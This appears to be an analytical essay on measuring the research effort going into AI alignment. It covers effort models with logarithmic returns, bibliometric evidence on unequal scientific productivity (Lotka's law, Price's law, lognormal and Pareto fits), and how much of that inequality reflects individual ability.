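# Unequal research productivity and how to measure the effort going into AI alignment

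## What effort models count, and why they predict logarithmic returns

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Funders and people thinking of joining the field want to know how much work it still needs and how much one more researcher would add. Effort models are a simple quantitative way to answer these questions. They relate effort, meaning the total research input to a problem over time, to the chance of solving the problem or to how much the research reduces risk.

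Most effort models treat every unit of input as equally productive, but a small share of scientists produces a large share of recorded results. Two fields with the same number of people can therefore put very different amounts of effective work into a problem. How much this should change the estimates depends on how unequal researchers are and why, and also on the form of the models, which usually make the chance of success depend on the logarithm of effort.

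### People, years and money

The simplest way to measure effort is to count people. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post, estimates on deliberately modest assumptions that one additional safety researcher is worth the equivalent of $5 million a year in donations by the standards of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A headcount counts someone who works on alignment one day a week the same as someone who works on it full time. Full-time equivalents (FTEs) correct for this by counting one full-time worker, or several part-timers who add up to that, as one FTE. A researcher-year is one full-time researcher working for one year. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) uses person-years to compare the field with older undertakings. It argues that AI safety looks harder than steam engines were and probably easier than the Apollo programme, and gives a guess of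 10 to 20 per cent for how much of the work is done.

Economists tend to measure effort in money. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, a conference paper hosted by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, measures spending as a share of GDP and compares spending on AI risk, with reservations, to the 4 per cent of GDP spent on mitigating Covid-19. Spending includes computing power and office rent as well as people. It also weights researchers by their pay, which was not designed to measure research quality.

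Headcount and annual spending are flows: they describe what goes in this year. The stock is everything that has gone in so far. The two are easy to confuse because under steady growth they rise in step. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of essays on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the relation. If this year's flow is R(0) and the flow has always grown at a rate f per year, the stock z is

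z = R(0) / (1 − 1/(1+f)),

which is close to R(0)/f when f is small, and the stock then grows at the rate f as well. Take an invented field with 100 researchers this year and growth of 25 per cent a year. Its stock is 100 + 80 + 64 and so on, or 500 researcher-years. If headcount jumps to 200 next year, the flow has doubled but the stock has only gone from 500 to 700. If headcount freezes at 100 instead, the stock takes five years to double and ten more to double again.

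### A problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 model concerns problems that need to be solved only once and that don't resemble any group of earlier problems closely enough for those earlier problems to provide an estimate. Examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a precise description of human values.

The box model assumes that such a problem has a difficulty D, and that researchers solve it all at once when they have put in D units of effort. It is meant for people too unsure of D to name even its order of magnitude. As a rough test, they should assign no more than 30 per cent probability to any tenfold range of difficulty, from X to 10X. Plotted against the logarithm of difficulty, their probability distribution will usually form a wide, smooth hump. The hump is roughly flat in the middle, so a rectangle can approximate it, hence the name "box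 model".

Let x be the effort at which the problem could first plausibly fall, and y the effort by which it would have fallen for certain. On the logarithmic scale the box has width w = ln(y/x), and its height must be 1/w because the probabilities add up to one. The chance of success by effort z is the share of the box that lies to the left of z:

P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Doubling cumulative effort from z to 2z adds ln 2 / w, whatever z is. By logarithmic returns, people mean that every doubling adds the same expected benefit. One more unit of effort adds a chance of 1/(zw), the derivative of the formula, which is inversely proportional to cumulative effort.

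If x is 100 researcher-years and y is a million (limits picked for easy arithmetic), then w = ln(10,000), about 9.2. The chance of success is 25 per cent by 1,000 researcher-years, 32.5 per cent by 2,000, 50 per cent by 10,000 and 57.5 per cent by 20,000. Both doublings add 7.5 points, although the first takes 1,000 researcher-years and the second 10,000. One more researcher-year adds a chance of about 1 in 9,200 at a stock of 1,000 and about 1 in 92,000 at a stock of 10,000.

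Those forecasts apply before any work has been done. If a field has already spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, D must be above 1,000. Removing the part of the box below 1,000 and rescaling the rest makes the chance of success per extra unit 1/(z ln(y/z)), or about 1 in 6,900 here, and raises the chance for the next doubling from 7.5 to 10 per cent. The 1/z factor does not depend on the box. Someone with no idea of x or y can start from a scale-free belief, one that has the same shape whatever unit is used to measure effort. Such a belief is a power law, and after z units without success it gives the next unit a c/z chance of success, where the constant c reflects how hard problems of this sort tend to be.

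For this reason Cotton-Barratt writes the marginal chance in general as k/z, and multiplies it by B, the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. The product kB/z corresponds to an informal rule that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours have used to compare causes, in which B is the scale of the problem, 1/z its neglectedness and k its tractability. In the box model k is p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time effort reaches y. Since y is inside a logarithm, a bad guess about it changes the estimate relatively little. In the illustrative case, raising y from a million to a hundred million lowers the chance per researcher-year by 40 per cent, while doubling z from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers it by 44 per cent. A hundredfold error in y therefore affects the estimate about as much as a twofold error in z, the amount of work already done, which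 is a good reason to care about how that work is measured.

The flow of spending matters again when other people will keep working on the problem anyway. In that case, an extra dollar now brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years, where R(n) is the spending in the year the solution would have come. With steady growth and some further approximations, that dollar is worth Bp / (R(0) ln(y/z)). Cotton-Barratt applies this formula to fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion (R(0)), a benefit of $1,000 billion a year (B), and a 50 per cent chance of success (p) by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level (y/z = 100). These rough inputs give $22 of benefit to society per dollar.

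The box is misleading when people know more about a problem than it allows for. If a problem includes a predictable 1,000 researcher-years of work as well as a part of unknown difficulty, nobody can succeed before 1,000 researcher-years, so the early returns are far from logarithmic. A slow but certain method that takes 100,000 researcher-years adds a spike at the upper end. If a solution may not exist, the result has to be multiplied by the probability that one does.

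### From one problem to a field

Alignment is a collection of problems, some of which may be easy. For fields like that, Cotton-Barratt argues for a "law of logarithmic returns" that applies both to the results a field actually accumulates and to its prospects beforehand. The argument assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that their benefits don't correlate strongly with difficulty.

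Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. There are about as many problems with difficulties between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, and on average they are equally useful. The second group takes ten times as many resources to solve and yields the same total benefit, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same benefit, and so does each doubling. Perfectly informed researchers would instead work in order of benefit per unit of resources, and ignorant ones would spread their time evenly over everything. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns in both cases, with a distortion in the second. In a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, spreading effort evenly made the marginal return fall by a factor of only 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units of resources, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200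 problems, and so a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9. The distortion arises because, as problems are solved, fewer remain to share the effort. Real fields usually acquire new questions as they go, so the distortion may well be an artefact of the model.

The law can fail near the beginning and the end of a field. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than the next best, because the returns then come in a single jump. This inequality among discoveries is separate from inequality among the people who make them.

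### When the units are unequal

Cotton-Barratt's two arguments, one about a single problem and one about a field, both treat z as a number of interchangeable units. When he introduced the box model, he acknowledged that a fixed difficulty is a simplification, because resources are not all alike and researchers can be lucky or unlucky. He expected that allowing for this would not change much, and left a closer analysis for later.

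Quality-weighted effort is the sum of researcher-years, each multiplied by that researcher's productivity relative to a reference researcher. If N is the cumulative number of researcher-years and q is their average relative productivity, quality-weighted effort is qN. If q stays constant as the field grows, doubling N doubles qN, so under the logarithmic formula the value of a doubling is the same as if all researchers were equally productive, however unequal they are. But if later recruits are weaker than earlier ones, or the field begins to attract stronger people, q changes and doubling N no longer doubles quality-weighted effort.

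One proposal for alignment does adjust effort for quality. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* cites a single predecessor, Jordan Taylor's 2022 post *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*. For scenarios in which safety work plausibly matters, Taylor took a 10 per cent chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided it by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution instead of the marginal contribution of a newcomer, and that 500 people should have a lot more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. The commenter preferred to spread the credence over doublings of cumulative "quality-adjusted" effort, with each doubling reducing the risk by a fixed percentage over some range. The commenter thought that if the next doubling reduced the risk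 by 5 to 10 per cent in relative terms, the results would be similar to Taylor's but a bit smaller.

The commenter offered the 5 to 10 per cent figure as a supposition and did not derive it from a record of past doublings. Taylor responded by adding a correction to the spreadsheet, but its strength also depends on a judgement, because the user has to answer a question about the effect of halving the field. Another participant doubted that anyone can write down the curve, since it may have bends and stretches of increasing returns that only people doing the research could foresee.

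The box model shows what the figure implies about the range of possible difficulty. This illustration assumes that a solution certainly exists within the box and would remove the risk entirely. A gain of 10 per cent per doubling then means w = ln 2 / 0.1, or about 6.9, so y is about 1,000 times x. A gain of 5 per cent means y is about a million times x. Someone who thinks the top of the range is only 30 times the bottom should expect a gain of about 20 per cent per doubling.

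A fixed relative reduction per doubling also differs slightly from logarithmic returns, because each doubling removes fewer percentage points than the last. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and each doubling cuts it by a tenth, the first three doublings remove 2, 1.8 and 1.6 points, and ten doublings leave a risk of about 7 per cent. Over two or three doublings, the difference is too small to matter compared with the uncertainty about the percentage itself.

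### Mean, median and heavy tails

The commenter did not say how to adjust for quality, and there are several ways to assign the weights. Describing any of them requires terms for unequal output. The ten researchers below are invented.

| Researchers | Output of each per year | Combined output | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 10 | 53% |
| The other nine | 1 | 9 | 47% |
| All ten | mean 1.9, median 1 | 19 | 100% |

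The mean is the total output divided by the number of people, here 19/10 = 1.9. The median is the middle value when people are ranked by output, here 1. Nobody in the table produces anything close to the mean. If we count the median researcher's output in a year as one unit of quality-weighted effort, a year of work by these ten people is 10 researcher-years and 19 units.

Which average people should use depends on what they know about their own productivity. Taylor argued that people who have no idea where they would fall among alignment researchers should treat themselves as a random draw and expect to contribute the mean. That seems right, but only until they learn where they fall. In the table, someone who learns that they are one of the nine should lower their estimate from 1.9 to 1.

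Two families of curves often appear in work on unequal output, and one is the lognormal. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. With σ = 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median, and the top tenth of people produce 39 per cent of the total.

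A Pareto distribution is a power law with a minimum value m. The share of people whose output exceeds some level s is

P(output > s) = (m/s)^α, for s of at least m.

The exponent α, called the tail index, determines how quickly the number of people above a productivity level s falls as s rises. Doubling s leaves a quarter as many people above it at α = 2 and half as many at α = 1, so a lower α means more inequality. When α is above 1, the most productive fraction t of people account for t^(1−1/α) of all output. The top tenth produce 32 per cent of the total at α = 2, 46 per cent at α = 1.5 and 90 per cent at α = 1.05. When α is 1 or below, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average in any real sample depends heavily on the most productive people who happen to be in it.

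A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to make up a large share of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since no adult is ten times as tall as the median. Pareto distributions with a low α are heavy-tailed, and so are lognormal ones with a large σ. The two can look similar over most of their range but differ greatly at the very top. About 1 person in 94 produces more than ten times the median under a lognormal with σ = 1, compared with 1 in 200 under a Pareto with α = 2. About 1 person in 490,000 produces more than a hundred times the median under the same lognormal, compared with 1 in 20,000 under the Pareto. A field of a few thousand people is too small to tell those last two rates apart by counting.

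## How unequally scientific output is distributed

Most of the evidence on unequal research productivity comes from counting publications. The best-known early count is by the mathematician Alfred Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*. He counted the entries under each surname beginning with A or B in the ten-year index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which covered nearly all the chemistry of 1907 to 1916, and this gave him 6,891 authors. He then did the same for the 1,325 people in Auerbach's *Geschichtstafeln der Physik*, a short book of tables that listed only outstanding contributions to physics, up to 1900.

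### Lotka's law

In both books the number of people falls in a regular way as the number of contributions rises. Lotka's law describes the pattern:

number of authors with x papers = C / x^n,

where C is the number of authors with exactly one paper. Lotka estimated n as 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists. At n = 2, a quarter as many people have two papers as have one, and a ninth as many have three. The share with exactly one paper is then 6/π², or 61 per cent. The real shares were 58 per cent in chemistry and 59 per cent in physics.

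The exponent n describes how the number of authors with exactly x papers falls as x rises, while the tail index α describes how the number above a given level falls as that level rises. Summing C/x^n over every x from s upwards gives the number of authors with at least s papers. For large s the sum is close to C / ((n − 1) s^(n−1)), so doubling s divides that number by 2^(n−1). This is a Pareto tail with α = n − 1. Lotka's exponents therefore put α at about 0.9 for the chemists and 1.0 for the physicists. Both are close to 1, and a Pareto distribution has a finite mean only when α is above 1.

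Such a law can't hold for arbitrarily large numbers of papers, since nobody can write an unlimited number. In Lotka's table it fails well below any physical limit. The inverse square law implies about 121 chemists with more than 34 papers and 69 with more than 60, but the table lists 55 and 14. Lotka had estimated the chemists' exponent from authors with 30 papers or fewer, because the numbers of authors above that were too small and erratic.

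Adding up the table gives the shares of output without assuming any law. The chemists wrote 22,939 papers, a mean of 3.3 each and a median of 1. The most prolific 10 per cent of authors wrote 53 per cent of the papers, and the most prolific 1 per cent wrote 16 per cent. The 83 most prolific authors together wrote slightly more papers than the 3,991 authors who wrote one each.

These shares depend on Lotka's decision to credit every joint paper to its senior author, which raises the totals of people who ran laboratories and lowers those of their assistants. The most prolific chemist, Abderhalden, had 346 papers in ten years, and Lotka suggested treating such figures separately because nobody produces that much unassisted. Auerbach's physics list included only contributions he judged important, and its exponent was nearly the same as for chemistry, which suggests that the inequality isn't just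 a result of prolific authors publishing more minor work.

By the 1970s people were applying the law well beyond chemistry and physics. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, objected that investigators had wrongly extended it to fields such as the humanities. The law is still used loosely. *MASLD and sarcopenia research (2012–2025)*, a survey of work on fatty liver disease and muscle loss, reports a close fit with an exponent of 2, although more than 85 per cent of the authors it covers wrote only one paper. An exponent of 2 would give 61 per cent. A share of 85 per cent requires an exponent of about 3.1, which means a tail index of 2.1 and much less inequality at the top. Surveys of a single topic also count someone with one paper on that topic as a one-paper author, even if they have written fifty on others.

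### Why a product of factors gives a lognormal

In 1957 William Shockley collected publication and patent records for people employed in research at Bell Laboratories, other large laboratories and university departments. According to the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, he found that their output followed a lognormal distribution. His data are more suitable for an effort model than an index of everyone who ever published, because they cover people employed in research.

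Shockley suggested that publishing a paper means clearing eight hurdles. A researcher has to:

- think of a good problem
- be able to work on it
- recognise a worthwhile result
- know when to stop and write up
- write adequately
- learn from criticism
- submit the paper
- persist with the changes a journal demands

If a person's output is proportional to the product of their chances of clearing each of eight hurdles, small advantages compound. Someone 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight produces about 26 times as much (1.5^8). Someone with almost no chance of clearing one hurdle produces almost nothing, however good they are at the other seven.

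The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities of similar size tends towards a normal distribution, so the product tends towards a lognormal. Output can be very unequal even if people differ only modestly at each hurdle. If a person one standard deviation above the median at any single hurdle is about 40 per cent better at it, the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm is about 0.35. With eight independent factors, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output is 0.35 × √8, or about 1. The spread is wider if people who are good at one hurdle tend to be good at the others.

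Shockley also compared output with pay. The best researchers might earn 50 to 100 per cent more than the average while producing ten times as much or more. A measure of effort based on salaries would therefore miss most of the inequality in output he found.

His samples were too small to show that the lognormal was the right curve. Zener (1970), in *Statistical Theories of Success*, used Lotka's larger sample of chemists for a better test. A Pareto curve with a tail index of 0.89 closely matched the numbers of authors with up to six papers, but above that the actual numbers quickly fell below the curve. The lognormal also fit badly. A lognormal plots as a straight line on suitable graph paper, but the chemists' data bent downwards, so a lognormal fitted to the ordinary authors would predict too many highly productive ones.

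Zener also treated output as a product of factors, but gave each factor a ceiling and made every value between zero and that ceiling equally likely. The mean of such a product is its maximum divided by 2^k, where k is the number of factors. Eight factors fitted the chemists' output over the whole range. Since everyone in the index had at least one paper, Zener counted only papers beyond the first, which averaged 2.32 per author. The implied maximum is 2^8 × 2.32, or about 600 papers beyond the first.

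The number of factors varied with the group. Three were enough for Shockley's data from a single laboratory, and Zener took them to be curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. The data for members of a professional society needed seven, and Zener guessed that the extra ones were things like time, facilities and stimulating colleagues. By Zener's formulas, the top tenth produce 38 per cent of the output with three factors and 71 per cent with eight. The labels for the factors are guesswork, but the difference in their number matters for effort models, because people doing the same job in the same place appear to be far less unequal in output than everyone who has published.

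### Price's law

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a simpler rule in 1963. Under Price's law, the square root of the total number of authors in a field write half its papers. In a field of 400 authors, 20 would write half the papers.

Price's law makes inequality depend on the size of the field. It implies that half the output comes from 10 per cent of the people when there are 100 of them, 5 per cent when there are 400 and 1 per cent when there are 10,000. Under a Pareto distribution with a fixed α above 1, the top 5 per cent have the same share of output at every size, so Price's law can be right for one size at most. For a field of 400 people, it is right if α is about 1.3.

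Price's law predicts that half of the papers in a field are written by a number of people equal to the square root of the total number of authors. It fits Lotka's data poorly. He counted 6,891 chemists, so the top 83 should have written half the papers, but they wrote 18 per cent. It took about 600 chemists to reach half. Among the physicists it took about 180 people, compared with the 36 the law predicts.

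Modern surveys of single topics look similar. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* covers 14,660 authors, so by Price's law 121 of them should have written half the papers, but the top 309 wrote only 24 per cent. *Knowledge Mapping of Enterprise Network Research in China* covers 968 authors, 20 of whom wrote 21 per cent of the papers. No other author had more than three papers, so the top 31, who should have written half, can't have written more than about 26 per cent.

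| Authors | Number | Square root | Share written by the most prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists, 1907–1916 | 6,891 | 83 | top 83: 18% |
| Physicists, up to 1900 | 1,325 | 36 | top 36: 22% |
| Online medical consultation | 14,660 | 121 | top 309: 24% |
| Enterprise networks in China | 968 | 31 | top 20: 21% |

Instead of the square root law, many surveys use a threshold that Price also gave, which defines a core author as anyone with at least 0.749 × √m papers, where m is the number written by the most prolific author. *Dispersion and Disparity*, on climate change communication, used this method and found 16 core authors, who had written 5.7 per cent of the papers.

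*A Bibliometric Analysis of Nurses' Job Satisfaction From 2004 to 2023* shows only that people with at least two papers wrote most of the papers it surveyed (63 per cent), which is a much weaker claim than Price's. It counted 3,124 such people as core authors. Under Price's law, a core that large would require nearly ten million authors in total, but the survey covers only about 12,000 papers. It also set the two-paper threshold by assuming that the most prolific author had written six, although elsewhere it credits one author with 46.

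### Millions of authors

Large databases avoid the problem of small samples and cover whole careers better than surveys of one topic. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas (2014), in *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity*, used 7.7 million journal articles published from 2003 to 2011 by about 9.6 million people. They divided the articles into 30 broad fields and counted each person once in every field they published in, which gave 17.2 million author records. On average, 69 per cent of the authors in a field published only one article in the nine years, and the most productive 5.9 per cent accounted for 35 per cent of the articles.

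Mean output differed greatly between fields, from about 1.5 articles per author in sociology to 8.2 in astronomy, but the shape of the distribution was much the same in all of them. It also stayed much the same when Ruiz-Castillo and Costas divided the credit for each article among its authors. But two features of the data exaggerate the inequality. The software that matched articles to people sometimes split one person into several, creating extra authors with only one article. Very large collaborations also inflate the highest article counts. One author in physics and materials science had 1,547 articles, more than 170 a year, in a field where some articles have over 3,000 authors.

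*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) found that of 15.2 million authors in the Scopus database between 1996 and 2011, only 150,608, or 1 per cent, published something in every one of the 16 years. They wrote or co-wrote 42 per cent of all the papers, and 87 per cent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations.

A paper with one continuous publisher and five other authors counts in full towards the 42 per cent, so that figure is not the share of the work done by the 1 per cent of scientists who publish continuously. Ioannidis and colleagues report a mean of 123 papers per person for the continuous publishers and 4.9 for everyone else, which implies that the continuous publishers have about 20 per cent of all authorships. By the same method, they have about 31 per cent of the citations.

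Even the 20 per cent figure overstates how much more productive continuous publishers are per year of work, because much of the gap in output comes from time spent on research. Many people who appear in a database once are students, technicians, doctors or engineers who did research for a short time. In an effort model that counts full-time researchers, such a person would count as a fraction of a researcher-year, or perhaps one or two, and a continuous publisher would count as sixteen.

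The continuous publishers themselves offer a rough way round this, since most of them probably had research careers throughout the period. They are much more equal than authors in general:

| Continuous publishers, 1996–2011 | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 94 | 123 | 220 | 528 |
| Citations | 1,536 | 2,550 | 5,647 | 15,769 |

A researcher at the 99th percentile had 5.6 times as many papers as the median researcher and about ten times as many citations. A lognormal with σ of about 0.7 fits the upper half of the paper counts fairly well, and one with σ of about 1 fits the citations very well. Under these distributions, the top tenth of researchers have 28 per cent of the papers and 39 per cent of the citations. These figures probably understate the inequality, because the requirement to publish every year excludes full-time researchers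 who rarely publish.

Citations are distributed more unequally among researchers than papers are, because a researcher's total citations depend on how each paper is received as well as on the number of papers. Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2017), in *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*, found that the most-cited tenth of papers from 2010 accounted for nearly half the citation impact of that year's papers. The share ranged from 41 per cent in the agricultural sciences to 69 per cent in the humanities. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas found almost no correlation (0.02) between the number of articles an author had and the mean number of citations per article. The number of papers a researcher has written is therefore a poor guide to whether those papers are influential, although it still affects the researcher's total citations.

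It is doubtful how far these patterns carry over to a new and narrow field. *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Soldatenkova, 2018) covered more than 31,000 scientists in one national research system, divided into 180 fields instead of 30, and used a measure that combines the quantity and impact of their work. Output was generally unequal, but the degree varied substantially between fields within the same discipline. The uniformity that Ruiz-Castillo and Costas found may come partly from averaging over such differences.

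### Lognormal or power law

Psychologists and management researchers have also debated how job performance in general is distributed. They traditionally assumed that it follows a normal distribution, with most people near the average. Herman Aguinis and colleagues argued that output in many occupations is far more unequal than that, and for a time they used the exponent of a power law to measure this inequality. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) then revised this view by comparing seven kinds of curve on 229 samples of about 625,000 people in total, including scientists, film directors, athletes, politicians and bank tellers.

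They classified 75 per cent of the samples as having an exponential tail, 6 per cent as lognormal and only 2 per cent as a pure power law. The commonest curve was a power law with an exponential cutoff, which multiplies the power law by e^(−λx). It follows the power law at first and then falls much faster, as Lotka's chemists do. (The "alpha" that Joo and colleagues use is the exponent n in Lotka's law, so it is one higher than the tail index.)

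Of the 229 samples, 54 are academic fields. Joo and colleagues classified 34 of these as power laws with a cutoff, 9 as lognormal, 3 as pure power laws and 1 as exponential, and left 7 undecided. Most of these classifications depended on tie-breaking rules. Statistical fit alone left 41 of the 54 fields undecided, including computer science. Of the other 13, more were lognormal than any other distribution.

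When several curves fitted, Joo and colleagues preferred the simpler of two related curves, and then the curve that can take fewer shapes. They regard the lognormal as more flexible than the power law with a cutoff, so they chose the power law with a cutoff whenever the two tied. To defend these rules, they tested them on data simulated from known curves. The full set of rules picked the right curve 91 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent without the last rule. This is a reasonable defence if real output follows one of the simulated curves, but nobody knows whether it does.

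A newer comparison favours the lognormal. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, examined the grant totals of 1,323 American computer scientists and 524 biologists. The lognormal fitted the upper 80 per cent of both groups. A power law fitted neither group, and a geometric curve, which has a thinner tail, narrowly passed the test of fit for computer scientists but failed it for biologists. The best-funded computer scientist had 10 times the median grant total, and the best-funded biologist had 13 times. Grants are an input to research, though, and the merit a committee sees in a researcher may not match what the researcher later produces.

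Nobody has settled which curve is right, but a pure power law that continues to the top does poorly in nearly all of these comparisons. The choice of curve also matters less than the amount of debate about it suggests. In the table below, the lognormal and the Pareto are illustrative curves, each set so that the top tenth produce exactly half the output. The chemists' figures come from adding up Lotka's table.

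| Share of output from the | Lotka's chemists | Lognormal, σ = 1.28 | Pareto, α = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 50% | 85% | 90% | 81% |
| top 20% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| top 10% | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| top 5% | 39% | 36% | 41% |
| top 1% | 16% | 15% | 25% |
| top 0.1% | 4% | 4% | 13% |

For groups as small as the top 5 per cent, the difference between the curves is smaller than the difference between counting papers and counting citations. The curves diverge at the top 1 per cent, which is four people in a field of 400. Which curve is right therefore matters little to someone deciding whether to fund another fifty researchers, but it does matter to someone who expects a single exceptional person to transform the field. There are fewest data at this extreme.

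The shape of the curve also gives little information about its cause. Luck, differences in ability, and early advantages that compound can each produce a lognormal distribution or something close to a power law.

### Alignment researchers

There is little direct evidence on alignment. A 2022 forum post estimated that about 400 people were working full time on AI safety, roughly 300 of them on technical research. The post also fitted Lotka's law to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment, and reported an exponent of 2.3 and about 80 people who had posted once.

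An exponent of 2.3 means a tail index of 1.3. It implies that 70 per cent of authors post only once, close to the 69 per cent that Ruiz-Castillo and Costas found for journal articles. It also implies that about 16 people have two posts, six have three and around a dozen have four or more. The fit depends almost entirely on people with one, two or three posts, so it can't show how productive the top few are. In Lotka's data, a curve that fitted the less prolific authors greatly overstated the number of very prolific ones.

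A commenter on the same post applied Price's law and suggested that 20 of the 400 people might be making half the contributions. A Pareto distribution with α = 1.3 gives the same answer, since its top 5 per cent produce 50 per cent of the total. The agreement is a coincidence of size, as with 4,000 people the same curve would give Price's 63 leading authors only 38 per cent. The other evidence in this section leads to lower figures. These are illustrations of what would follow if the 400 resembled other groups, and none of them is a measurement of alignment research:

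| If the 400 people resembled | Share of the top 20 | People needed for half the output |
|---|---|---|
| Price's law | 50% | 20 |
| Lotka's chemists, by papers | 39% | 35 |
| Continuous publishers, by citations | 26% | 63 |
| Continuous publishers, by papers | 17% | 97 |

The last two rows are probably the better comparison for a count of full-time staff, because they exclude most of the people who did research only briefly. Output is still very unequal in both rows.

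These figures all measure publication, and a post on the Alignment Forum is an especially weak unit of progress because it may be a major result or a short comment on someone else's idea. Some alignment researchers publish mainly in papers, and those inside companies may do valuable work that they never publish. A six-month window also makes steady but slow researchers look like people who post once and leave. Contributions to alignment could be more unequal than any row of the table shows if a few ideas matter far more than the rest, or less unequal if the most frequent posters are mainly the people who most enjoy posting.

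## How much of the inequality belongs to the researcher

A publication or citation record reflects at least four things. Ability is what a researcher brings to any project, including skill, judgement and energy. Luck is the chance involved in which projects work out and which papers catch on. Accumulated advantage is what earlier success brings, such as a reputation that attracts citations. Resources are the students, money, equipment and co-authors a researcher works with.

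An effort model should include only the part of the inequality that would follow a researcher into a new field. Suppose a chemistry professor with six doctoral students starts working on alignment. If the students stay behind, so does the work they did. If they come too, the headcount already includes them, and crediting the professor with their papers would count their work twice. Citations attracted by the professor's name aren't research, and one lucky project doesn't make the next more likely to succeed.

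The direct test would be to follow many researchers as they move from one field to another. The available studies instead compare papers within a career, applicants on either side of a funding cutoff, and professors at different universities.

### A personal factor times a random draw

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. It measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. Shuffling the citation counts among each person's papers did not noticeably change the typical age at which the best paper appeared. The age of peak achievement therefore depends on how many papers people publish at each age.

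The rule would hold if every physicist drew papers from the same lottery and prolific ones simply had more tickets. But physicists with the same number of papers differ consistently in how often other people cite them. The Q-model allows for this by writing the impact of a paper as

c = Q × p,

where c is the number of citations after ten years, Q is a fixed factor for each scientist, and p is a random draw from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Both Q and p are lognormal. To estimate Q, one averages the natural logarithm of c over a scientist's papers, subtracts 0.92 (the average logarithm of p) and takes the exponential. This is the same as dividing the geometric mean of the citation counts by about 2.5. Because of the logarithm, one spectacular paper has little effect on Q. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 1.5, 3.3 and 10.

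In the fitted model, the variance of the logarithm is 0.93 for luck (p), 0.21 for Q and 0.33 for the number of papers. Q therefore accounts for only 18 per cent of the variance in the impact of a single paper (0.21 out of 1.14), and luck accounts for the rest. Over a career, most of the luck averages out. The table below uses these variances in an illustrative calculation for someone with 28 papers, the typical number in the model.

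| Source of differences in career citations | Variance (logarithms) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.21 | 27% |
| Number of papers | 0.33 | 43% |
| Tendency of people with a high Q to publish more | 0.18 | 23% |
| Luck of individual papers | 0.05 | 7% |

So the luck of individual papers explains little of the inequality in career totals. Ability may not explain all of the rest, because Q and the number of papers may both reflect reputation and resources.

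Q is fairly stable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95 per cent of them, the two values differed by no more than chance would produce. Over shorter stretches of 30 papers, Q varied slightly more than the model allows in about a quarter of physicists. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a constant Q works for comparing scientists but can't describe how impact changes within a career.

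A stable Q is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. A physicist's Q could be stable because they spent thirty years in the same well-funded department with the same collaborators. Sinatra and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the differences in Q, including team effects and discipline, and found no simple explanation. They leave open how much Q depends on a scientist's education or institution.

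### Can reputation alone produce a high Q?

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, built a model in which talent plays no part. It relies on researchers' habit of copying references from other papers' bibliographies. Simkin and a colleague had earlier estimated, from the way identical misprints spread, that about 80 per cent of citations are copies. In the model, 1,000 identical scientists publish 25 papers each and receive their first citations at random. After that, the chance that someone copies a citation to a paper rises with the logarithm of the total citations that paper's author has so far.

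If citations were pure luck, the chance that one scientist had three of the 25 most-cited papers would be about 0.2 per cent. In Simkin's model this happened in more than half of the simulations. Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of their curves for the pure-luck model, which made pure luck look worse than it should.

Simkin's simulation shows that a few people having several highly cited papers each is not enough to prove that they have more talent. But every scientist in it publishes all 25 papers at the start, so it doesn't model how a career unfolds. Real careers provide some evidence against a strong effect of reputation. Sinatra and colleagues found that the papers physicists published after their most-cited one received no more citations than those they published before it. If fame attracted citations, the later papers should have received more. The test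 isn't perfect, because citations are counted over ten years, and a paper published just before the breakthrough can also benefit from its author's new fame for most of that time.

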